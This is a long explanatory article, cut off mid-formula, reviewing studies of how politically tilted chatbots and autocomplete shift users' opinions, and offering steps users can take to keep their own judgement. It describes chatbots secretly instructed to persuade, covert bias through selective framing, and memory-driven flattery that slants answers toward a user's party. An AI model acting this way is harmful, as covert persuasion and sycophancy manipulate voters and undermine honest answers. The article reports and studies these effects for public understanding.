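To test whether a tilted answer changes its reader's opinion, researchers have to make a model partisan themselves. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) did this by adding hidden text to everything participants sent to GPT-3.5. The 299 participants, half Democrats and half Republicans, each talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version without knowing there were others.

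In one task, participants learned about obscure political topics. Conservatives usually support two of these, unilateral foreign policy and covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Liberals usually support the other two, multifamily housing and the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. Compared with the neutral model, the conservative model made both Democrats and Republicans less favourable to the liberal topics, and the liberal model made both less favourable to the conservative topics. Democrats who used the conservative model and Republicans who used the liberal model therefore moved against their own party's usual position, although many Republicans may not have known that their party had a position on the Lacey Act.

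On the liberal topics, the neutral model also moved people in both parties in the liberal direction, and the liberal model had no detectable further effect. The neutral model declined to take a stance on 76% of the Political Compass questions, but it might have had a tilt that the quiz failed to detect. Alternatively, people might like a wildlife law better once they know what it does. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no group that learned about the topics from another source. It therefore measures differences between models rather than distance from a true neutral point.

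In the other task, participants acted as the mayor of a city and divided spare money among four services. The model commented on their plan, they discussed it, and they submitted a final version. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, when people talked to a model from the opposite side:

| Service | Democrats, conservative model | Republicans, liberal model |
|---|---|---|
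| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

In both cases, participants moved a little over 8% of the money from services their own side tends to favour to those the other side favours. Compared with people who had the neutral model, the changes were significant only for education and veterans among Democrats, and for education and public safety among Republicans.

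These are large shifts for a chat that averaged about five exchanges, but the task encouraged them. Participants had already received criticism of their plan from the model, 48% asked for its opinion, and no real school's money was at stake. When the same people were learning about obscure topics, only about 6% asked for the model's opinion, and most began by asking what the topic was.

To see how the partisan models swayed people, Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques in the budget conversations, such as appeals to values or authority. The techniques didn't differ significantly between the three versions, but the framing did. The conservative model talked about the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one talked about equity and vulnerable residents. Neither had to say anything false. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety call this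 sort of selection and emphasis covert bias, and here it changed how people divided an imaginary city's budget.

People seem better able to resist a chatbot's arguments on familiar subjects. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) used defence spending, on which many Americans already have a view. A chatbot that argued for cuts persuaded some moderates, but liberals tended to resist one that argued for increases, often citing social welfare or their opposition to war. Aldahoul and colleagues likewise found that people changed their views less when a model argued against their own party. They had predicted no difference, and their pilot had suggested the opposite, so they want the result replicated before anyone relies on it.

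### Writing with suggestions

Autocomplete works differently, because people may use the text they read in their own writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one answer. The assistant changed both what people wrote and what they said in a survey afterwards. Fisher and colleagues put the effect on the views people expressed at about half a standard deviation, several times the effect of GPT-4o's default history summaries.

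Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci at Cornell University, have now published a larger study in *Science Advances*, with 2,582 participants in two experiments. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, gives the details. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. For some of them, GPT-3.5 suggested continuations of about 24 words that favoured testing, and the writer could accept one by pressing the tab key. Someone who typed "Standardised tests are" might have seen "one of the few fair ways to compare pupils from different schools". (That example is invented.)

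Afterwards, people who had seen the suggestions were nearly half a point more favourable to testing on a five-point scale than people who had written alone. Another group read the model's arguments as a list, then wrote without autocomplete. The list changed opinions less, so the information in the arguments can't explain the whole shift.

About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its words, but their attitudes still differed from the control group's. Because they rejected the suggestions, they were probably less supportive of testing to begin with. If so, their attitudes moved further than the comparison shows.

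The second experiment accounted for people's starting opinions by recording the views of 1,097 participants weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 made suggestions that leaned left or right depending on the topic. The control group's views did not change, but the other participants moved towards the model's position.

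Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism, and she listed three candidates. Under cognitive dissonance, people who have written something they don't quite believe feel discomfort and change their opinion to relieve it. Under self-perception, people infer their opinion from what they wrote, as they might infer somebody else's from an essay, without any discomfort. Under biased scanning, after people spend ten minutes with arguments in favor of testing, those arguments come to mind when they give their opinion in the survey.

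The first two explanations don't easily account for the people who accepted no suggestions, unless the suggestions also changed the sentences they wrote themselves. Biased scanning doesn't easily explain why the list worked less well, since the list gave people the same arguments. Timing may explain the difference. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI suggestions, describes how a suggestion arrives just when the writer is looking for the next idea, and so influences which idea feels natural to pursue. The study isn't strictly causal, as the paper notes, but its account would explain why rejecting a suggestion offers little protection, because by then the writer has already read it and has to think of something else to say.

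All of these autocomplete experiments used suggestions that researchers had deliberately biased. They show that writing assistants could shift opinions, but they don't estimate the effect of suggestions in an ordinary email program. They also measured attitudes soon after the writing, so it is unclear whether the effect lasts or builds up. For conversations, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found a shift of only 0.034 standard deviations. The shift was small mainly because persuasive conversations rarely arose, so the study doesn't settle whether the effects of repeated exposure add up.

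### Do people notice, and does noticing help?

Most of the writers who saw biased suggestions described the assistant as reasonable and balanced, and most rejected the idea that it had influenced their thinking. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, calls this influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

In the second autocomplete experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it right afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in opinion. "Nothing helped," Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to work because similar ones have reduced the effect of misinformation.

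In the experiment with partisan chatbots, 54% of the people who talked to a biased model said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased. Their opinions shifted about as much as those of people who hadn't noticed the bias. This is weaker evidence than the failed warnings, because the experiment didn't randomly assign who noticed. Some people might also have recognised the bias only when asked about it at the end, too late to discount what the model had told them. With roughly a hundred people in each biased condition, Fisher and colleagues could also have missed a moderate difference.

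There is only weak evidence that knowing more about AI protects people from being swayed. Among Democrats discussing the conservative topics, those who said they knew more about AI than most people shifted less. Two of the budget results pointed the same way but fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants rated their own knowledge, and those who rated it highly also differed in other ways; among Republicans, for example, they had more education. The defence-spending study also found that AI literacy gave modest protection, while recognising the bias did not. Aldahoul and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found no relationship between familiarity with language models and persuasion. This doesn't strictly contradict the other findings, because using chatbots a lot is different from understanding how they can mislead.

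Warnings worked better in more recent experiments, at least in conversations. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to models instructed to change their minds, about housing policy in one study and about one of 15 political questions in the other. Some participants first read a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in their views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second study, some participants also learned which side the model would argue for, but this made no detectable difference. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general.

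Part of that reduction might have occurred because people who had just read that a machine would try to manipulate them didn't want to admit that it had succeeded. The housing study's outcome measure included a choice of which charity should receive $100, which is somewhat harder to fake than an opinion, but this was only one of five items.

It isn't clear why a warning should work in a conversation and fail with autocomplete. The wording, topics and models all differed, and nobody has tried the same warning in both settings. One plausible reason is that a person in a conversation can argue back. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT's training data were skewed against their party. The strongest version of the warning, which included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive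 with a politician from the other side, reduced persuasion by 28%. The transcripts show that people who saw it also wrote more and argued more. A writer can't argue with an autocomplete suggestion, which disappears by the next keystroke.

But in that experiment ChatGPT was telling people the truth, or at least what most academic economists believe. Every participant held a view that the profession rejects, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. After three rounds of conversation, 34% of those who got no warning had abandoned the view completely, compared with 22% of those who got the strongest warning. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings had made people resist a correction as readily as others had resisted a slant.

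## How large is the effect in ordinary use?

In most of those experiments, researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. People using a chatbot for their own purposes mostly ask about other things, so the effect of a model's lean also depends on how often contested questions come up and how the model answers them in the user's own account.

### What 160 voters got from ChatGPT

The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University ran its audit of ChatGPT's memory in the last four days before the 2026 midterms. The 160 participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each question through each participant's own account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions included where the Senate candidates stood on corporate corruption and whom to vote for if the cost of living mattered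 most. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) and were not told which answers had used memory.

Answers can differ by chance, so the researchers measured how much further apart two answers' ratings were when one answer used memory than when neither did. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. On average, memory moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. These standard deviations describe the spread of the answers' ratings, so they can't be compared with shifts in people's opinions, which the audit didn't measure.

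The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both with memory on. The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources. Answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to a passage the project published with the results. Other chatbots may give open advice more often. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on the eve of the election that chatbots were recommending candidates.

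The analysis is preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change. The measured effect may also be too small, because ChatGPT can often see a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off, so the answers used for comparison may have been partly personalised.

A slant towards the user has different consequences from a fixed tilt. Write *t* for the tilt that everyone gets and *f* for the strength of the flattery, with negative numbers favouring Democrats:

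> slant for a Democrat = *t* − *f*
>
> slant for a Republican = *t* + *f*

If the two parties are the same size, the average slant equals the fixed tilt, *t*, and the gap between the parties is twice the flattery, 2*f*. A fixed tilt can therefore shift an electorate's average opinion, while flattery mostly keeps the two sides apart. Tilt and flattery can also offset each other. In one of the audit's examples, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about the price of medicines asked for voting advice. The answer leaned Democratic (−1.5) without memory and scored 0 with it, so flattery made the answer balanced. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the score went from 0 without memory to −3 with it, and the second answer recommended the Democratic candidate.

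### How often politics comes up

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) measures how often Claude users raise politics, based on 250,000 conversations from one week in late September. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and in 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for.

Those shares rose sharply as the vote approached. On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. People were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. A tilt in the model's answers could matter more in those contests than in a Senate race, because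 voters usually know less about them and have fewer other sources to check the answers against.

### Eight weeks with a hidden persuader

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* is the closest thing to a test of persuasion in ordinary use. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla wanted to know what a company could achieve by secretly instructing its chatbot to push one policy. They built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and image features like those of commercial chatbots, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants could import their preferences from the chatbot they already used, and they spent four weeks getting used to the new one before the experiment began.

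The policy was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The researchers expected opinions on it to be easy to shift, because few politicians talk about it and many Americans have no firm view. It also connects naturally to everyday subjects such as jobs and money.

They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against the person's existing view on basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, but at most once per conversation and in only a sentence or two. Another 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used it without the instruction, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

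| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support or opposition on a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages on basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The effect of the hidden persuasion was barely detectable. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069, and the 1-point shift on the monthly payment could easily be chance. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over the eight weeks. It was somewhat larger when the chatbot argued for basic income (0.057) than when it argued against it (0.022), perhaps because the arguments against often began by conceding the policy's benefits.

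### Was the message too rare or too weak?

Many participants in the hidden-persuasion group never received the message. After five weeks, only a third had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had had such a conversation. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

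The published effect of 0.034 is an average over everyone in the group, including the 40%. If the instruction did nothing to people who never saw basic income mentioned, the whole effect must come from the others:

> effect per exposed person = 0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla make the same kind of calculation but count people as exposed only if the chatbot argued its assigned side with them, rather than mentioning the policy and hedging. Being in the group raised the share of exposed people by 51 percentage points, and their estimate is 0.068. This also assumes that the hedged mentions had no effect. If they had one, 0.068 is too high.

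Either way, the effect on an exposed person was less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. If everybody had been exposed, the tenfold difference would have shrunk to five- or sixfold, so the rarity of exposure explains only part of it. Most of the remaining difference is probably because a couple of sentences about basic income in a conversation about rent are much easier to ignore than a sustained argument. People whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the chatbot the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those expected to give it the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

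The timing of the measurement also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. The effect of the hidden instruction was 0.099 among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had done so in the seven days before it. The researchers didn't randomly assign those openings, so this is only weak evidence that the effect fades within days.

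Participants in the hidden-persuasion group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they didn't use it any less during the study. Velez and his colleagues conclude that a company has to choose between persuasion that works and persuasion that goes unnoticed, and that manipulation would drive customers away. This is a good argument when a company suddenly adds an instruction, as the episode with Grok and South Africa showed. It is weaker when the tilt comes from training, because that tilt is there from the user's first conversation, and switching to a rival chatbot won't reveal it if most of them lean the same way.

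### When the user raises the subject

The main experiment also differs from an ordinary tilt in that its chatbot had to work its argument into conversations about something else. An ordinary tilt affects the answer when a user asks about a contested question directly. A smaller experiment on the same platform comes closer to that.

In July, before the main study, the researchers randomly assigned 4,423 participants to one of two versions of the chatbot, which differed only when social media came up. One version argued that social media is good for mental health, and was instructed not to volunteer harms or caveats and to look for sources that supported the benefits. The other gave both sides roughly equal weight. The researchers then paid participants to discuss social media with their assigned version.

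Afterwards, people who had used the one-sided version were 0.168 standard deviations more favourable to social media than people who had used the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101. Over the following five weeks it was between 0.06 and 0.08, and after about nine weeks it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

This comparison is useful because it sets a tilted answer against a balanced one on the same subject. Most of the experiments on reading and conversation lacked such a comparison, or used a neutral model that may not have been neutral. The effect also appeared in the beliefs that an omission would be expected to change. Participants hardly changed their minds about whether social media keeps people in touch with friends and family, but they became less likely to agree that too much of it harms young people, or that scientists consider it harmful. Agreement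 with the last of these, a belief about the state of the evidence, was still about 0.1 standard deviations lower eight weeks after the first survey.

The researchers didn't preregister the analysis, and they instructed the model to persuade, which made it more one-sided than most commercial chatbots, so 0.168 is probably too high for an ordinary tilt. Experiments with unmodified models found smaller effects or none. A fair guess is that when someone asks about a contested question, an ordinary tilt shifts their opinion by between zero and 0.1 standard deviations, and that much of the shift fades within a month or two.

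### The case that it hardly matters

One argument that tilt has little effect on public opinion is that any one subject seldom comes up. On the experimental platform, immigration accounted for 0.3% of conversations and abortion for 0.04%. At ten conversations a week, the average user would discuss immigration about once every eight months. People who discuss politics more often are likely to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

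In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the lab experiments, which he considers contrived.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for signs of AI persuasion in the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending but did badly. Tadepalli argues that Republicans should have beaten their polls if the advertisements had worked, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them.

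That last argument is weak because polls miss for many reasons. Most chatbots lean left, so the same reasoning could treat the polling error as a sign that they moved voters, and the error is poor evidence for either claim. The rest of Tadepalli's evidence concerns campaigns that had to interrupt people to reach them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a ballot measure is already paying attention, so the difficulty Simon describes mostly does not apply. The remaining difficulty is that such questions are rare, though they are about ten times as common on election day as in September.

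### Do small shifts add up?

The opposing argument accepts that each shift is small, but points out that a fixed tilt pushes everyone in the same direction. Suppose that 5 million people vote in a state, and that 8% of them use chatbots for election information, which is Pew's figure for US adults. That is 400,000 voters. If a tilt moves one in a hundred of them from one candidate to the other, 4,000 votes change hands. The margin between the candidates changes by twice that, or

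> 8,000 / 5,000,000 = 0.16 percentage points

which would decide only a very close race. If every voter used a chatbot in this way, the same tilt would change the margin by 2 points. (The one in a hundred is an assumption; it happens to match the 1-point shift from eight weeks of hidden persuasion, which was itself indistinguishable from zero.) Flattery of the same strength would have almost no effect on the margin, because the votes it moved would roughly cancel out. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla agree that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

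It is less clear that shifts add up within one person over time. The effect of the social media experiment fell to 60% of its original size in three weeks, which means that about 84% survived each week. At that rate 0.035 would be left after nine weeks, close to the 0.03 that the researchers measured. Now suppose that somebody has a conversation like that every *w* weeks and that each one adds its full effect. The shift just after the latest conversation eventually settles at

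> 0.168 / (1 − 0.84ʷ)

With a conversation every eight weeks, the accumulated effect comes to 0.22 standard deviations, not much more than the effect of a single conversation. With one every week, it would exceed one standard deviation, which is hard to believe, since hearing the same case again probably adds less each time. For most users, then, the effect of a tilt on a single issue would have little chance to build up.

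This calculation is too reassuring, partly because persuasion may leave a lasting effect that steady fading would not predict. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had models argue for policies in text conversations with British participants. The models were instructed to persuade and to supply plenty of information, and they beat champion debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the models' effect was still 1.9 points, down from 12.9. The original 12.9 points mark the upper end of what one conversation can do. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the models made about 37 checkable claims in each, so a slanted paragraph in answer to a quick question would have a far smaller effect.

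People may also resist a chatbot's arguments less than they would a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. The subjects were matters of opinion such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, so people may well argue harder about immigration.

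The larger gap in the evidence is that the hidden persuader pushed one policy, and the final survey measured opinions on that policy alone. A chatbot that leans left does so on many subjects, such as taxes, policing and the minimum wage. At ten conversations a week and Claude's September rate of 5.75%, a user would have about 30 conversations a year that touch on politics or social issues. Few would return to the same question, but many could lean in the same direction, and a person's general outlook might shift even if no single opinion moved enough to measure. Velez and his colleagues reply that a broad slant would give outside auditors more chances to detect it. Testers have indeed detected one repeatedly, but detecting it doesn't stop it from influencing people.

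Current evidence better supports the first reading, that the effect is small, for single issues and the near future. The best field experiment found almost no effect, even though its chatbot was set up to persuade and its topic was chosen because opinions on it should be easy to move. The second reading, that small effects add up, rests mainly on multiplying them across many users and on a kind of accumulation that the experiment wasn't designed to measure. It becomes more plausible as more people take political questions to chatbots, and it applies best to contests such as judicial races, where voters ask for help choosing and one answer may be most of what they read. A direct test would give thousands of people either a commercial model or a version retrained to be more even-handed, let them use it for a year, and measure their opinions on dozens of issues.

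## What can users do to keep their own judgement?

If an ordinary answer shifts an opinion by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, most questions don't justify precautions. Precautions make more sense before a user makes a decision, such as how to vote on a local ballot measure.

Suppose that a tenant will vote next month on whether her city should adopt rent control, in the form of a law that stops landlords raising rents by more than 3% a year. She wants a chatbot's help, but she wants the opinion to be her own. (The tenant, the city and everything the chatbots tell her are invented.) She could take nine steps:

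| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down your view, your reasons and how sure you are | Direct, but mixed |
| 2. Switch the chatbot's memory off | Indirect |
| 3. Ask in neutral words | Indirect |
| 4. Ask the mirror-image question in a fresh chat | Indirect |
| 5. Ask for each side's case as its holders would put it | Direct on facts, indirect on values |
| 6. Separate facts from values, and check the facts in named sources | Indirect |
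| 7. Ask what the answers left out | Reasoning |
| 8. Consult a second model, from another developer and country | Indirect, and discouraging |
| 9. Write your conclusion with the chat closed | Indirect |

Direct evidence comes from experiments in which people did something close to the step. Indirect evidence comes from tests of models or of people doing a different task. "Reasoning" means that the step is supported by an argument from how tilted answers work. The evidence covers steps individually, so it doesn't show how much all nine steps would achieve together.

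### Think first

Before opening the chatbot, the tenant writes a short note saying that she will probably vote yes on the rent cap and is about 65% sure. Her reasons are that two families on her floor have had to leave and that the landlord did nothing to earn the increase. She would change her mind if the cap made it much harder for newcomers to find a flat. Writing down what would change her mind will save her time later, because she will know which facts to check.

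The note also gives her a more reliable record of her earlier opinion than memory does. In the trolley experiment, people who had read opposite advice gave different accounts of what they would have decided without it. Someone who writes nothing down may believe that she held her new opinion all along.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested what happens when people think before they use a model. They had 393 Americans act as city councillors and decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated if the city dropped its lawsuits against the company. Participants had seven documents, some of them irrelevant or unreliable, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending their decision. Some could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o only in the first third of that time, some throughout,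 some only in the last third, and some not at all.

Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and assessments of how trustworthy those documents were, and lost points for mistakes and repetition. One-sidedness is the gap between the number of arguments for the offer and the number against it.

| Access to the model | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | One-sidedness, 30 minutes | Documents recalled (of 7), 30 minutes |
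|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 3.79 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 3.34 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.42 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 4.41 | 2.99 |

People in a hurry do better to start with the model. With 30 minutes, however, people who started on their own tended to write better essays. None of the differences between pairs of groups at 30 minutes was statistically significant, but the reversal between 10 and 30 minutes was.

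In one experiment, people who worked alone for 20 minutes and then used the model made about as many arguments as people who never used it, but their essays were significantly less one-sided. Eight of the 48 people in that group had argued only against the offer they were writing about, and they added about two arguments in its favour after consulting the model. Thinking alone therefore has a drawback, since people with plenty of time and no model piled up reasons for one side. The experiment supports thinking first and then asking the model, at least when there is time for both. It doesn't show that this protects anyone from a model that favours one side, because the researchers had no reason to expect this one to favour the company or the city.

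Other evidence suggests that the protection is partial. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology experts, specialists made their own estimate before they saw an AI system's. The weight they gave to the advice can be written as

> *w* = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

and it averaged 0.51, so they moved about halfway. They moved further under time pressure. If the tenant did the same after a chatbot left her with the impression that the cap had a 35% chance of being a good idea, she would go from 65% to about 50%. That could be perfectly sensible if the chatbot knows more than she does. But she can see that she has moved, and by how much, only because she wrote down the 65%.

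It may also help to read something written by a person before reading the chatbot's answer. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people Amazon's AI summaries and customers' reviews of four products, including a camera and a dog leash, in varying order. The summaries had more influence when people read them first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had affected them more. Opinions about products like these are easier to change than opinions about rent, so the study only weakly supports reading the city's own analysis of the measure first.

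### Ask both ways

Next she switches memory off, or opens a temporary chat that doesn't use it. In the Princeton audit, memory moved ChatGPT's answers only slightly towards the user's party, so the benefit is small, but this step is easy. She should also ask her question without mentioning her own opinion or that she rents.

Her wording matters more. If she asks "Why would a rent cap help tenants?", a helpful model will give her one side's arguments. A more neutral question is "What would probably happen if a city with a housing shortage capped rent rises at 3% a year, and who would gain or lose?" The evidence for this step comes from tests of models, which often treat the wording of a request as an instruction. They probably did so with the supposedly neutral prompts in the Swedish study.

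Telling the model to be neutral helps somewhat. In the study that Harrison describes in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025), such an instruction reduced the slant that American readers saw. It also weakened Qwen's preference for China but didn't remove it, so users still need to check an answer that sounds more neutral.

For the mirror-image question, she opens one chat and asks for the best case for adopting the cap, then opens another and asks for the best case for rejecting it. The rest of the wording stays the same. She needs separate chats because the second answer would otherwise respond to the first. Then she counts:

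| | Case for the cap | Case against the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 410 | 395 |
| Factual claims with a hedge such as "may" | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Named sources | 5 | 2 |
| People described | A widow who can stay in her flat | None |

The two answers are almost the same length, so they look balanced at a glance, but the hedges, the sources and the mention of the widow all favour the cap.

One pair proves little, since the same request can produce a different answer each time. Suppose she repeats the exercise twice more and the case against gets more hedges all three times. Even if the model had no tilt, one side or the other would come off worse in all three pairs a quarter of the time (2 × ½³). The exercise can catch a large difference, but she would need far more pairs to measure a small one. Researchers use matched requests to detect tilt in models, but that doesn't show that making the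 comparison improves users' opinions.

Hedging one side more than the other can also be justified. Most academic economists doubt that rent control brings all the benefits its supporters expect, so accurate answers might well hedge the case for it more than the case against it. A user can ask the model what evidence supports each claim, hedged or not, to check whether the difference in confidence is justified.

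### Let each side speak for itself

A list of arguments for and against can still misrepresent the people on each side. So she asks for the case for the cap as a tenants' organiser would make it to other tenants, and the case against as a landlord with two flats would make it to a friend. The second answer might leave out the usual point about lower investment and focus on a boiler that went up in price by 20% when the rent could rise by only 3%. If she knows a landlord, she can show him that answer and ask whether it gives his reasons, which is Anthropic's Ideological Turing Test with a real person as the judge.

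Experiments on AI debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them, provide the best evidence for hearing two opposed cases. Researchers study debate mainly as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

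In the debate group, the share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single adviser, who argued for one of the statements whether or not it was true, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the debate group started below chance and finished only a little above it. When the researchers asked about a related matter that the debate hadn't covered, 58.4% answered correctly, which was not significantly better than chance.

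In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims about it were true, over 896 sessions. When two GPT-4o advisers argued opposite sides, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer about half the time, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The advantage of debate over a single adviser was 15.2 percentage points for people with mainstream views, but for sceptics it was 4.7 points and could have been chance.

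In that experiment, a single adviser often talked people out of a right answer. In 140 sessions, the person began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Afterwards, only 49.3% of the answers were still right.

Both sides in these debates came from the same model, so the tenant can stage one without subscribing to a second. The debaters also answered each other, unlike two separate essays. To get the same exchange, she can paste the organiser's case into the landlord's chat, ask for a reply, and then do the reverse. A model that leans one way may still write a better reply for one side. Every question in these experiments had a correct answer, so the results don't show that a debate improves a judgement about whether existing tenants matter more than newcomers.

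### Separate the facts from the values

By now she has perhaps a dozen claims. "The cap would keep some tenants in their homes" is a factual claim. "People who already live here should come before people who want to move in" is a value claim, and no source can settle it for her. "Rent control doesn't work" mixes the two, because whether it works depends on whom it is supposed to help.

She doesn't have to check everything. Her note said she would change her mind if newcomers could no longer find flats, so the claims that matter most are that builders would start fewer flats and that landlords would sell flats they now let. For each claim, she asks the chatbot for a named source, opens it, and looks for the figure. She also checks whether the law studied resembles the one on her ballot. A cap that exempts new buildings, for example, gives builders less reason to stop.

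People often skip this step even when it is easy. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reviews evidence that people rely too heavily on chatbots and concludes that this appears to be true even when they can search the web. In one part of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered the same questions in two stages and changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases, although their confidence went up in 19 and down in 8. Their reasons for losing confidence included broken links and disreputable sources. A source can make people less sure without changing their answer, which is a reason to decide beforehand what finding would change it.

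Using a model may also make people less attentive to sources. In the contaminated-water experiment, people with 30 minutes and constant access to the model correctly judged the trustworthiness of 34.0% of the documents, compared with 44.3% for those without access. Zhi and colleagues advise caution about this result because the effect was modest. Still, the tenant should open the study herself instead of asking the chatbot to judge it.

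Then she asks what is missing. "Did you leave anything out?" is a weak question, because a model can always add something and present the answer as complete. She will learn more by asking about specific groups who might be missing from the answers, such as future residents, tenants in flats that the law exempts, and taxpayers who would pay for enforcement. She can also ask what a well-informed opponent of the answer would say it omitted, and then ask the same about the answer for the other side.

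No experiment directly supports this step, but even though she may not know which fact is missing, she can notice that nobody has mentioned newcomers. She should ask for missing points and reach the verdict herself, since arguing against a first answer made the models in Lee and colleagues' study more biased.

### Three models are not three opinions

When a second chatbot agrees with the first, its agreement is much weaker evidence than an independent second opinion. Language models are more like three friends who recommend the same plumber after reading the same review than three who formed their opinions separately.

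Suppose that each model's answer to a question can be placed on a scale from left to right, and that it misses the level answer by

> miss = *b* + *e*

Here *b* is a lean that all the models share, and *e* is a further error that varies from question to question. Let the variance of *e* be the same for every model, and let *r* be the correlation between any two models' errors. If someone averages the answers of *n* models, then

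> variance of the average / variance of one model = *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*

With three independent models, *r* is 0 and the ratio is 0.33, so averaging removes two thirds of the variance. With *r* = 0.8, it is

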